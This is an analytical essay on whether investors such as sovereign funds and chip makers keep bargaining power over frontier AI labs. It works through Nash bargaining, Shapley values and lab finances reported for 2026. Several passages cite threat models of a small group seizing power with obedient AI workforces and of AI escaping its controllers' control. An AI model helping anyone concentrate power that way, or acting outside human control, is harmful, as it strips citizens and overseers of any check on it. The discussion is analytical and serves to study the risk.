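# Whether capital keeps bargaining power against whoever controls advanced AI

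## The question, the parties and the two arguments

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, need huge amounts of compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run the models). Much of the money for it has come from outside investors, including sovereign wealth funds and several chip makers and cloud companies that also sell equipment to the labs. Because the labs want the money, investors can attach conditions to it. People who think about advanced AI disagree about whether investors could still do so once AI can do the work of a lab's employees and of the police and courts that make a lab pay its debts.

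MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is one of these investors. It holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in the summer of 2026 it closed a new fund of close to $50 billion, according to Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence*. Suppose MGX offers one of those labs $10 billion towards its next data centre. It could ask for shares or interest in return. It could also pay in instalments, each due only when the building reaches a certain stage, and reserve the right to take the chips if the lab stopped paying. Labs do sign terms of this general kind. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes contracts between Anthropic and its suppliers that set when the company can draw financing, which deliveries release a payment and what happens if rent goes unpaid.

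MGX may not be able to push very hard, because the labs have other offers. *AI infrastructure rises from niche to global asset class* (Khan, 2026) reports a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that he called six global financing companies about a pool of money for AI infrastructure and none turned him down. Huang sells the chips that go into such infrastructure, so he is not a neutral source. Still, Anthropic had plenty of money even before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, cites the company's own filing, which lists $112.4 billion in cash and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. A lab with that much money can turn down a fund that wants a seat on its board.

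The same offer could also come some years later, when the lab's AI systems run its research, write its software and operate the machines that guard the site. The lab might want the $10 billion as much as ever, since it would still have to buy turbines and land from somebody, or it might want nothing that MGX has. By then MGX would also hold shares from its earlier deals, and it would have to wonder whether anybody could make the lab pay out on them.

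### The parties and what they bargain over

The controller is the person or group whose instructions the most capable AI systems in fact follow. That could be a lab's executives, its board or a government. A patron is a wealthy person, fund, firm or state that finances or backs a controller but does not control the AI. MGX is a patron of three labs. Google is a patron of Anthropic because it owns a large part of the company, and it may also be a controller because it develops its own models.

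Bargaining power is the share of the joint gain that a party can secure, given what each side would have without a deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that the data centre would be worth $40 billion to MGX and the lab together. Without a deal, MGX could invest elsewhere and end up with $12 billion, and the lab could build something smaller worth $20 billion. These are their outside options. They total $32 billion, so the deal creates a gain of $8 billion, and the two sides bargain over how to split it. If the lab finds another lender and its outside option rises to $28 billion, there is no gain left for MGX to claim a share of.

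That sum does not include MGX's total wealth. A patron with fifty times as much money gets better terms only if the controller would be worse off without it.

### Money, shares and power plants

The word "capital" covers money, legal claims such as shares and debt, and physical capital such as chips and power plants. A single loan can involve all three. In late 2026 Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend up to $667 million to Humain, a Saudi AI company whose owners are state-controlled. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* describes one loan for graphics processors drawing about 25 megawatts and a larger one for substations, transmission and grid connections. As Humain draws on the loans, the money goes to equipment makers and builders, Humain gets the processors and substations, and the fund gets a promise of repayment.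 That promise could become worth much more or much less than the equipment the fund paid for.

Money is worth what sellers will give for it. MGX can buy chips with its $10 billion as long as chip makers sell to anyone who pays. If a government rationed chips and sent them all to a lab it favoured, MGX would still have its $10 billion but could not buy any chips with it.

A share is a claim on part of whatever a company earns and pays out, and it depends on someone being able to enforce that claim. Amazon owns about 14.6 percent of Anthropic, as Zinner reads the final prospectus, and at the offer price of $83 that stake was worth roughly $159 billion. If the people running such a company later moved its models into a new firm that they owned, shareholders would still hold the same shares in the original company. They could sue, but winning would help only if somebody could make the losing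 side comply.

A power plant can produce electricity whether or not the courts are functioning. Its owner can switch it off, which a shareholder cannot do to a lab, and that is a real threat against a customer with no other supply. But a plant can't be moved, so whoever has armed control of the land around it controls the plant. Even if nobody seizes the plant, the owner loses the threat if the customer can build a replacement quickly.

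### Why money might stay decisive, and why it might not

The argument that money keeps its bargaining power starts with data centres, which need chips, electricity, cooling and land, all of which have owners who expect payment. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, Anthropic had about $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, against revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Better AI should also make money more useful to the people who have it. Today a rich person can fail to recruit a brilliant engineer at any salary, but anyone with enough chips and access to the model could run another copy of an AI engineer. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, predicts that automation will by default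 send less income to workers and more to owners of capital, who could become even more disproportionately powerful. Competition also helps patrons, since a lab that refuses a fund's terms may fall behind a rival that accepts them. Labs also need permits and political goodwill, and money helps to get both. If all this is right, AI will strengthen patrons' position as it weakens workers'.

The case against capital keeping its bargaining power starts from why a lab takes a financier's money and later repays it. The lab needs the money because engineers, builders and chip makers will not work for nothing. It repays because it may want to borrow again, and because a court backed by police would otherwise force it to. If AI that follows the controller replaced all those people, each reason would weaken. 80,000 Hours describe how a small group might seize a government using only AI workforces, and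 add that strikes and uprisings would be less effective if machines did all the economic and military work. Their argument is about workers and citizens, but extending it to financiers is a short step, because money is a way of getting other people to do things and a controller who can already get everything done has no use for it. A fund would still have its contract, but would struggle to enforce it against a controller who has the machines.

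The two sides disagree about whether the controller of advanced AI would still need something from people who can refuse to provide it, and they could disagree about this even if they agreed on every technical forecast. Chips are the hard case for the argument that financiers lose their bargaining power. A lab whose AI could do every desk job could dismiss its entire staff, but it still wouldn't own a chip factory and would depend on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures advanced chips. For the argument to hold, either AI and robots must also replace the suppliers' work, or the controller must be able to take the factory by force.

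It also needs two kinds of replacement, which might arrive years apart. A lab with no human employees cannot simply ignore its debts if it is in a country with ordinary police. A government with an automated army but no chip industry can ignore its creditors at home, but it would still have to buy chips from abroad. So a patron might lose its legal protection while the controller still needed the patron, or keep that protection long after the controller had stopped needing the patron.

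Things may not go so far in either direction. 80,000 Hours accept that AI might be less powerful than they fear, that other developers might catch up with the leader, and that people who hold power now will fight hard to keep it. Large investors are among those people, and if they saw what was coming, they would have lawyers and friends in government working for them well before any lab could do without humans.

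### Earning more and deciding more

Much of the confusion on this subject comes from failing to separate whether capital earns more than labour from whether the owners of capital can make whoever controls advanced AI do anything. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. If automation then cuts wages to 10, owners collect the other 90. Those figures don't show whose orders the machines follow. If the owners are several million people with pension accounts, and one government controls the data centres, the owners have become much richer but none of them can give the machines an instruction. They might keep receiving their 90 only because the government has seen no reason to stop it. 80,000 Hours also treats gaining political power as a separate step from gaining wealth, and one that existing laws and institutions might block.

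Anthropic's shares show that income and control can be separated without automation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, sets out several classes of stock. Class N shares carry the same claim on profits as the ordinary Class A shares, but no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic sold about $26.0 billion of them to seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, alongside its public offering in November (Anthropic, 2026). A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders formed, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company elects the majority of the board, currently four of the seven directors. Class N shares generally become voting shares when their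 holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, but all the Class A shares together have only 49.9 percent of the vote on general matters.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, an explainer for small investors, frames this as the difference between owning a company and controlling its decisions. On the day trading began, chief executive Dario Amodei told the new shareholders, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," in a message that appears in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. No one has yet seen whether he could keep to that in a year when the company badly needed money. The suppliers also have contract rights, which can put pressure on the company in ways that shares cannot. Zinner adds that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

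Control rights, such as votes, board seats and vetoes, are legal powers to decide. They determine who ought to direct a company, but its AI systems may follow someone else's instructions. If the executives with access to the systems defied the board, the directors would have to rely on enforcement, meaning the courts, police, soldiers and technical means that make others respect a claim. A patron's shares depend on the same enforcement. The definition of a controller therefore depends on whose instructions the systems actually follow, which a company's charter may not reliably show.

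### An assumption, and where AI stands in late 2026

All of this assumes that the AI obeys somebody. If it doesn't, neither the controller nor the patron holds the power they are bargaining over. That assumption could be wrong. In his listing-day message, Amodei named loss of control over increasingly powerful systems among the risks and wrote that the most difficult safety work was still ahead. 80,000 Hours points out that someone planning to seize power with AI might hold back for fear that it would turn on them.

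Today's AI has not replaced the labs' own staff. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure of a year earlier, and ended the quarter with about 5,300 employees. That is a very small staff for so much revenue, but the company still listed hiring and keeping skilled people among its uses for the money from the share sale. It clearly hopes to need them less for some of the work. thezvi reads the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI.

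Forecasts of full replacement vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave an even chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and an even chance that it would automate all human occupations by 2116. The 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar-sounding questions is a good reason not to rely on either date. The survey also predates the models of 2026.

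The police officers, judges and soldiers who enforce the law are also still human almost everywhere, and the largest labs still have to deal with the institutions that employ them. Anthropic could not lawfully complete the sale of any shares in its offering until the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, declared its registration effective on 18 November 2026. It began trading the next day.

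## How a bargain divides the gains, and who can be replaced

In the invented example of MGX and its lab, a deal made the two sides $8 billion better off than they would have been apart. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to divide such a gain, now known as the Nash bargaining solution. Each side gets what it could have had without the deal plus a share of the gain, and the shares are equal unless there is reason to think one side bargains better. MGX would get its $12 billion plus half of the $8 billion, or $16 billion, and the lab would get $24 billion. Nash chose the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If MGX gains x billion, the lab gains 8 − x, and x(8 − x) is largest when x is 4.

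Suppose another fund makes an offer that raises the lab's outside option from $20 billion to $24 billion. The gain from dealing with MGX shrinks to $4 billion, so MGX gets $14 billion and the lab gets $26 billion. The offer costs MGX $2 billion even though the lab never accepts it.

When one side is more patient or more skilled, economists replace the half with another fraction. This helps fit data but explains little, because the fraction includes the effect of everything that changes the result except outside options. Nash's rule also covers only two parties. With several funds, what each can get depends on the deals the lab could make with the others.

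### One lab and many financiers

Suppose a lab and any one of n financiers can together build a data centre worth 1. Each financier has enough money to pay for all of it, and nobody can build anything alone.

One way to divide the 1 is the Shapley value, which gives each party the value it adds when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. A lab and two financiers, A and B, can join in six orders. In four of them, the lab joins after at least one financier and is credited with the full 1, because its arrival makes the data centre possible. In the other two, the lab joins first, and the financier who joins next gets the credit. The lab therefore gets two-thirds, and A and B get a sixth each.

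With n financiers, the lab gets the credit unless it arrives first, which happens in one of every n + 1 orders. Its share is therefore n/(n+1). The financiers split the remaining 1/(n+1) equally, so each gets 1/(n(n+1)). With ten financiers, the lab gets about 91 percent and each financier gets less than 1 percent.

The core, which is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by leaving and making its own deal, gives competing financiers less. Suppose the lab keeps 0.9 and pays A 0.1, while B gets nothing. The lab and B could drop A, build the same data centre and share A's 0.1 between them. The lab could replace any financier it pays in the same way, so with two or more financiers the only division in the core gives the lab everything. With a single financier, the lab has nobody to switch to, so every split is in the core, including one that leaves the lab with nothing.

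Data centres may be too expensive for one fund. If the lab needs k of the n financiers, it gets the credit only when at least k of them arrive before it. In a random order, the number who arrive before it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n, so the lab's Shapley value is (n−k+1)/(n+1).

| Financiers available | Financiers needed | Lab's Shapley value | All financiers together | What the lab gets in the core |
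|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | anything from 0 to 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 9% | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 18% | 82% | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 9% | 91% | anything from 0 to 100% |

The two methods disagree most when the lab needs nine financiers out of ten. The Shapley value gives the financiers 82 percent in total, because in most orders of arrival the lab still needs more financiers when it joins. The core gives them nothing, because the lab can replace any financier who wants a profit with the one left over. Which result is more realistic depends on how easily the lab can switch. The core is a good guide if the lab can talk to every fund at once and replace one in an afternoon. But if replacing one takes six months of legal work while the building site stands idle, even a replaceable fund can charge something to stay.

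The same arithmetic applies with the roles reversed. If two labs compete for one financier, who will fund only one of them, the financier's Shapley value is two-thirds of the gains and each lab's is a sixth. In the core, the financier takes everything. If there are several labs and several financiers, and each financier can fund one lab, the side with fewer members takes all the gains in the core. Three labs facing ten financiers would keep everything, because the seven financiers left without a deal would undercut any financier that was making money. If ten labs faced three financiers, the financiers would keep everything for the same reason.

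A lab may also be able to build something worth s by itself. It then bargains only over the remaining 1 − s, and its Shapley value becomes s + (1−s) × n/(n+1). If s is 0.9, even a sole financier can expect no more than 0.05. Being able to fund its own work therefore protects a lab even when it has only one possible financier.

Finance as a whole can be indispensable while each financier is replaceable. In the case with ten financiers and a lab that needs one, removing all ten reduces the value to zero, but removing any one changes nothing. The enormous sums that labs need show only that they depend on investors as a group, which is not enough to give any single investor power over them. If Jensen Huang did call six financing companies and all six accepted, none of them was in a position to ask for much.

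### What people did when they bargained

People don't bargain exactly as the theory suggests. In *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining*, Kagan, Hyndman and Qi (2026) had 290 people at an American university play entrepreneurs and investors for real money. Each startup could take up to 200 units of investment. It had a one-in-five chance of returning eleven times the investment and otherwise returned only the original amount, so a fully funded startup was worth 600 units on average. In some sessions, one investor held all 200 units. In others, two investors held 100 each and bargained separately with the entrepreneur, without seeing each other's offers.

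The theory being tested extends Nash's solution to several simultaneous negotiations. It predicts that an entrepreneur who would have nothing without a deal keeps 33 percent of the company with one investor and 47 percent with two, because with two she can walk away from one and still open at half size. But entrepreneurs who raised the full amount kept 43 percent with one investor and 35 percent with two. Having two investors did make them less likely to get nothing, which happened in 2 percent of negotiations, compared with 17 percent with one.

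Kagan and colleagues found that the results fit much better if the players expected that failing to agree with one investor would end the other deal too. Each small investor would then have nearly a veto, as in the last row of the table. In other sessions, entrepreneurs could earn 160 without any investment. This raised their share to 48 percent when they bargained with a single investor but made almost no difference when they bargained with two.

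The researchers then recruited 96 more people for a version in which each of two investors could fund the whole startup, which is the case closest to the worked example. Entrepreneurs with no outside option now kept 50 percent of the company on average when they raised the full amount, and 56 percent when they raised all of it from one investor. The Shapley value for these numbers would leave the entrepreneur with 44 percent. The core would leave her with 67 percent, since the investor would get back only the 200 she had put in. Having two investors compete therefore helped entrepreneurs, but left them well short of the core's 67 percent. Oddly, entrepreneurs who did have an outside option kept less against two large investors (43 percent) than against one (48 percent), though that gap could be chance.

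The participants in the experiment were students with at most three minutes to strike a deal, far less time than a sovereign wealth fund has. Real deals also show a different pattern. Across 2,747 investment rounds at American software startups, Kagan and colleagues found that investors tended to get a smaller combined share when there were more of them, especially in larger rounds. They warn that this may be because good startups attract more investors and give each of them less. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that having more funds makes a lab stronger, since a lab that needs money from all ten of its funds may be worse off than a lab with one big backer.

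### Acting together, and breaking ranks

Financiers gain most from negotiating as a bloc, instead of competing, when the lab can most easily replace them. If a lab has ten potential financiers and needs only one, forming a bloc raises their combined Shapley value from 9 percent to 50 percent, and each member's share from about 0.9 percent to 5 percent. If the lab needs all ten, forming a bloc lowers their combined value from 91 percent to 50 percent, because it replaces ten vetoes with one.

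A pact among funds not to undercut each other is easy to break. Suppose ten funds agree to demand half the gain whenever a lab raises money, and to share it equally. One of them could quietly offer to fund the whole project for slightly less than half. It would collect almost 0.5 of the gain at once, compared with 0.05 a round if it kept to the pact. If the other nine react by competing freely from then on, no fund earns anything in later rounds.

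Let δ be the value today of a unit of profit in the next round, allowing for impatience and for the chance that there won't be a next round. Staying loyal is worth 0.05/(1−δ) in total, which is at least 0.5 only if δ is at least 0.9. For a pact of n members to hold, δ must be at least 1 − 1/n. If each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, δ is at most 0.8, so a pact can't hold more than five members together, however patient they are.

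A pact among investors would therefore be weakest when they most wanted it, once they saw AI threatening their position. An investor who thinks that a lab will soon fund itself, or win the race outright, expects few further funding rounds. That investor has more reason to take the best deal available now and less reason to worry about what the other funds will do later.

Several things could hold financiers together anyway. A small group can watch its members, and published terms make cheating easier to spot. Lenders often form syndicates, in which each lender funds part of one loan on common terms and a lead bank negotiates for all of them. Competition law limits how far rivals may cooperate beyond that. A government can coordinate financiers much more simply, by giving orders to the funds and banks it owns.

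The investors' other interests divide them. If MGX withheld money from one of the three labs it has invested in, it would lower the value of its shares in that lab and perhaps raise the value of its shares in the other two. Google both backs Anthropic and competes with it. Chip makers and cloud companies want orders as well as dividends, so a lab can win one of them over with a purchase contract that would be no use to a pension fund.

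Nvidia also shows how a financier can be hard to replace without any pact, because far fewer companies could supply its chips than could supply its money. Forward Future, an AI newsletter, argues that AI models are hard to protect and easy to learn from, so the profits go to whoever controls the bottlenecks to large-scale deployment, such as chips and compute. A chip maker that invests in a lab may get better terms than a bank offering the same amount because it can withhold chips as well as cash, but it has that leverage only while the chips are scarce.

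### Whether a patron could replace the lab

A patron's own outside option depends on whether it could back a different lab and do about as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that a typical lead lasted about seven weeks. The count runs to about the middle of 2026, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the finding about GPT-4 in July.

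The seven-week figure is for individual models, though, and a patron backs a lab. A lab that replaces its own leading model adds another model to the count but stays in first place. Some labs also go a long time without leading. According to ProPakistani, Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's first model to top the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, with 161 points against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

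Anthropic kept its investors when it was out of first place. It raised $30 billion in February 2026, before Fable 5 regained the lead. That lead was also tiny. The best score on the index has been rising by roughly 15 points a year, so a single point is less than a month of progress. In early September Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on a different set of tests, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, with Meta as the third-ranked lab. A fund that fell out with one of the top two labs would still have had another leading lab to invest in.

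A patron could also start from an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, estimate that such models match what the best labs had about six months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks, which makes some models' scores on its index too high. If open-weight developers do this more than the leading labs, the real lag may be longer.

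Goldstein and Salib use the six-month lag to answer the claim that AI will end up with one dominant supplier. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, saw a tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models, meaning that one firm could serve the whole market more cheaply than two. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, judged parts of the AI supply chain to be monopolies or oligopolies already. Training a model is very expensive but answering one more question with it is cheap, a cost structure that railways share. A popular model also collects data from its users, which might make it better and more popular.

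Goldstein and Salib reply that following is much cheaper than leading. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a far better model, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib accept that this figure leaves out the research behind V3, but they point out that others can now use the results. They cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. Ability also rises slowly with computing power, so a lab that stops slightly short of the frontier saves most of the cost. They don't expect user data to keep the leader ahead either, since labs now improve their models largely by having them practise on problems that engineers have built.

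I find this persuasive about models but less so about labs. <br>

A new entrant could copy last spring's best model for a modest sum, but it would still need the chips to serve millions of customers. The size of Anthropic's purchase commitments suggests how much money that can take. But new labs have raised that kind of money before, and investors can create a rival to a lab as well as look for an existing one. Goldstein and Salib recall that in 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the key invention behind today's language models, and financiers still backed OpenAI and Anthropic.

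When competition makes labs easy to replace, a patron can demand a larger share of a lab's profits, but the same competition reduces those profits. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which the four leading AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their margins to about 1 percent, leaving each with $100 billion in profit. In this scenario, society does very well but the financiers get poor returns.

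### Whether AI research could make one lead last

Followers have been able to catch up partly because the leader's progress has been gradual. A lab whose AI did its research might advance too quickly for them to keep up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this process as a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which makes research more productive and so leads to better algorithms. They ask when the loop would produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up without any extra researchers or compute.

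Their condition is that three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort
- the increase in effective research effort from a more capable AI
- the increase in AI capability from more efficient algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort each roughly triple every year, which makes the return to research about 1. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5, on a scale derived from Epoch's index. Each extra point on the index would then have to make AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive. From AI engineers' reports about their own work, they estimate the actual figure at around 9 percent, so the loop has about 60 percent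 of the strength it would need.

The 9 percent is a rough calculation from self-reports, and they think the true value has been rising. The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. If that were right and research effort still only tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough for acceleration. But research effort has probably been growing faster as well, which would push the threshold back up. It seems that acceleration has not clearly begun and that nobody can rule it out for the next few years.

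Acceleration alone would not give one lab a lasting lead, since a follower could enter the same loop a few months later. But the faster algorithms improve, the more extra compute a late lab would need to match the leader. If they improve threefold a year, a lab six months behind needs about 1.7 times as much compute as the leader to get the same result, and a rich patron could buy it the difference. If they improve tenfold a year, it needs 3.2 times as much. At a hundredfold a year, it needs ten times as much, and there may not be that many chips for sale. The leader could also keep its best models to itself, so that followers could not learn from them.

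Several of the bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues discuss would slow the leader down. AI may be good at improving some parts of the training process but poor at improving others. If two steps use equal amounts of compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the total falls by about half, and further improvements to that step save almost nothing. AI might also become excellent at research on algorithms without getting much better at work that customers pay for. A lab with such an AI would be far ahead technically but still need outside money.

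Research also needs compute to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its released models. A lab with a million AI researchers would have many more experiments to run. If compute limited those experiments, automating research would at first make the lab more dependent on its patrons and chip suppliers.

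Investment can also strengthen a lab's lead. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which a more capable AI attracts more funding, which pays for the compute to make the AI more capable still. They note that labs have funded their spending mostly from outside investment rather than revenue. A fund that expects one lab to extend its lead has good reason to buy that lab's shares, which helps the lab do so. Investors as a group would have more bargaining power if a second lab stayed competitive, but each would prefer that others pay to keep it competitive.

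## What outside money pays for today, and what it gets in return

A lab that would run out of money without its investors has to listen to them, and the leading labs now differ widely in how much they need that money. OpenAI is on course to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more than they cost in the first half of the year, the first time they had produced cash, Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026).

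### Where a dollar goes

If a pension fund bought shares in Anthropic's November offering, its money went to Anthropic, which will probably spend much of it on renting computing power. Computing cost Anthropic almost $9 billion from January to June 2026, equal to a little over half of its operating costs, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic pays firms including Amazon, Google and SpaceX, which buy the chips, put up the buildings, arrange the grid connections and pay the electricity bills. A chip designer such as Nvidia pays part of the price of each processor to TSMC, which makes it, and another part to the company that makes its memory.

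The firms that rent out compute need outside money too. SpaceX has a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Anthropic warned in its filing that its suppliers rely on such financing, and that without it the capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered." A lender that has never dealt with Anthropic could therefore delay Anthropic's next model by refusing to lend to a cloud company.

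Some of the money returns to the investors as revenue. The seven companies that bought $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares alongside the offering all sell chips, memory or computing. They were Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani*. If Nvidia buys shares and Anthropic's cloud suppliers spend that money on Nvidia's processors, Nvidia has in effect accepted shares as part of the payment for those processors.

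Labs pay their staff partly in shares, which reduces the cash they need for salaries. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, but a profit of $1.6 billion on a measure that leaves out pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity. The difference of about $2.3 billion used no cash, but it left Anthropic's shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

A lab never has to repay money it raises by selling shares, but it must repay a loan on a fixed date. A long computing lease works much like a loan, since the supplier buys the chips now and the lab promises years of rent. Anthropic has only $6.2 billion of debt, according to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026), but its leases and purchase commitments come to about $900 billion, with $70 billion due within 12 months. These contracts give cloud companies a firmer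 hold on Anthropic than shares would, because Anthropic largely could not cancel the $518 billion of compute commitments listed in a September draft of its prospectus, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Revenue from customers is the only large source of money that gives no financier a claim on the lab.

### The accounts of three labs

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), and the public learns about its finances through leaks and accounts of what it has shown investors. xAI no longer has separate finances. SpaceX merged with it in February 2026, in a deal that Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026) puts at $1.25 trillion, and now reports a single AI business made up of the Grok chatbot, the social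 network X and a fast-growing set of data centres. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June.

An American prospectus must contain audited annual accounts, but quarterly figures are normally unaudited. This applies to Anthropic's and SpaceX's figures for 2026 as well as OpenAI's, though shareholders can sue a company that misstates its figures in a public filing.

Press reports give two figures for OpenAI's third-quarter loss. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays press accounts of an investor presentation that put the operating loss at $10.9 billion. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) cites a Financial Times figure of about $13.5 billion, which includes pay in shares. The lower figure probably excludes that pay, since it equals 109 percent of revenue and OpenAI told investors that its adjusted operating margin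 was −109 percent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade. The details of OpenAI's latest funding round come from Xataka's *OpenAI va camino de gastar 45.000 millones de dólares este año* (2026), and those of SpaceX's AI business come from CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*.

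| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX's AI business, including xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | $7.6 billion, mostly from renting out compute |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion, or $13.5 billion with pay in shares | SpaceX describes a need for sustained investment before steady profits |
| Cash | $3.9 billion gained from operations, first half of 2026 | $45 billion used up in 2026 (forecast) | $16.4 billion of capital spending, third quarter |
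| Compute commitments | about $900 billion | about $750 billion | earns most of its revenue by selling compute to others |
| Latest fundraising | $107.3 billion share sale, November | $20 billion sought, about $11 billion raised by early November | SpaceX's $75 billion share sale, June |
| Status of the figures | company filings, 2026 figures unaudited | unaudited, from investor documents and unnamed sources | SpaceX's published results, unaudited |
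| Main sources | Khaleej Times, Nolan, Ortutay | PYMNTS, Dina, Hindustan Times, Xataka | CNA, Ortutay |

Anthropic received about $105 billion of the $107.3 billion, before fees. Its seven founders sold more than 23 million of the shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and received nearly $2 billion for them at $83 each.

OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it is not short of cash, but its sales have stopped growing as planned. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites an unnamed Reuters source as saying that OpenAI told investors in October that its annualized revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, would rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of December. According to unnamed people cited by Hindustan Times, it was still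 about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below an internal target for the quarter. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone, to $81 billion, according to its filing.

### When a lab can pay its own way

Let C be what a lab spends on compute in a year, R its revenue, and m the share of revenue left after all other costs. The lab has to raise C − mR from outside. If C is 100 and m is 0.5, a lab with revenue of 70 must raise 65, and one with revenue of 140 must raise 30. The lab needs no new outside money once its revenue reaches C/m, which here is 200, or twice its compute spending.

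But C changes too. If it grows at the same rate as revenue, so does the shortfall, and the lab gets no closer to independence however much it earns. The table starts with the same lab and doubles its revenue every year.

| Year | Revenue | Must raise if compute spending stays at 100 | Must raise if it grows by half each year | Must raise if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
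| 2 | 140 | 30 | 80 | 130 |
| 3 | 280 | 0 | 85 | 260 |
| 4 | 560 | 0 | 58 | 520 |
| 5 | 1,120 | 0 | 0 | 1,040 |

The lab whose compute spending grows by half each year is the hard one to judge. It needs more outside money in its third year than in its first, so it looks as dependent as ever, but by its fifth year it needs none. Before then it must raise about 288 in total, and an investor who stops paying in the third year could still ruin it.

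OpenAI's own forecasts resemble that case, since its spending is due to grow quickly but more slowly than its revenue. It expects revenue to triple from about $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027, but its cash shortfall to fall only from $45 billion to $40 billion. Its total payments, which equal revenue plus the shortfall, would therefore rise by $65 billion, from $80 billion to $145 billion. If revenue only doubled and OpenAI could not cut those payments, the 2027 shortfall would be $75 billion. It would probably be somewhat lower, because fewer customers need less computing, but much of the spending is under contracts that OpenAI has already signed.

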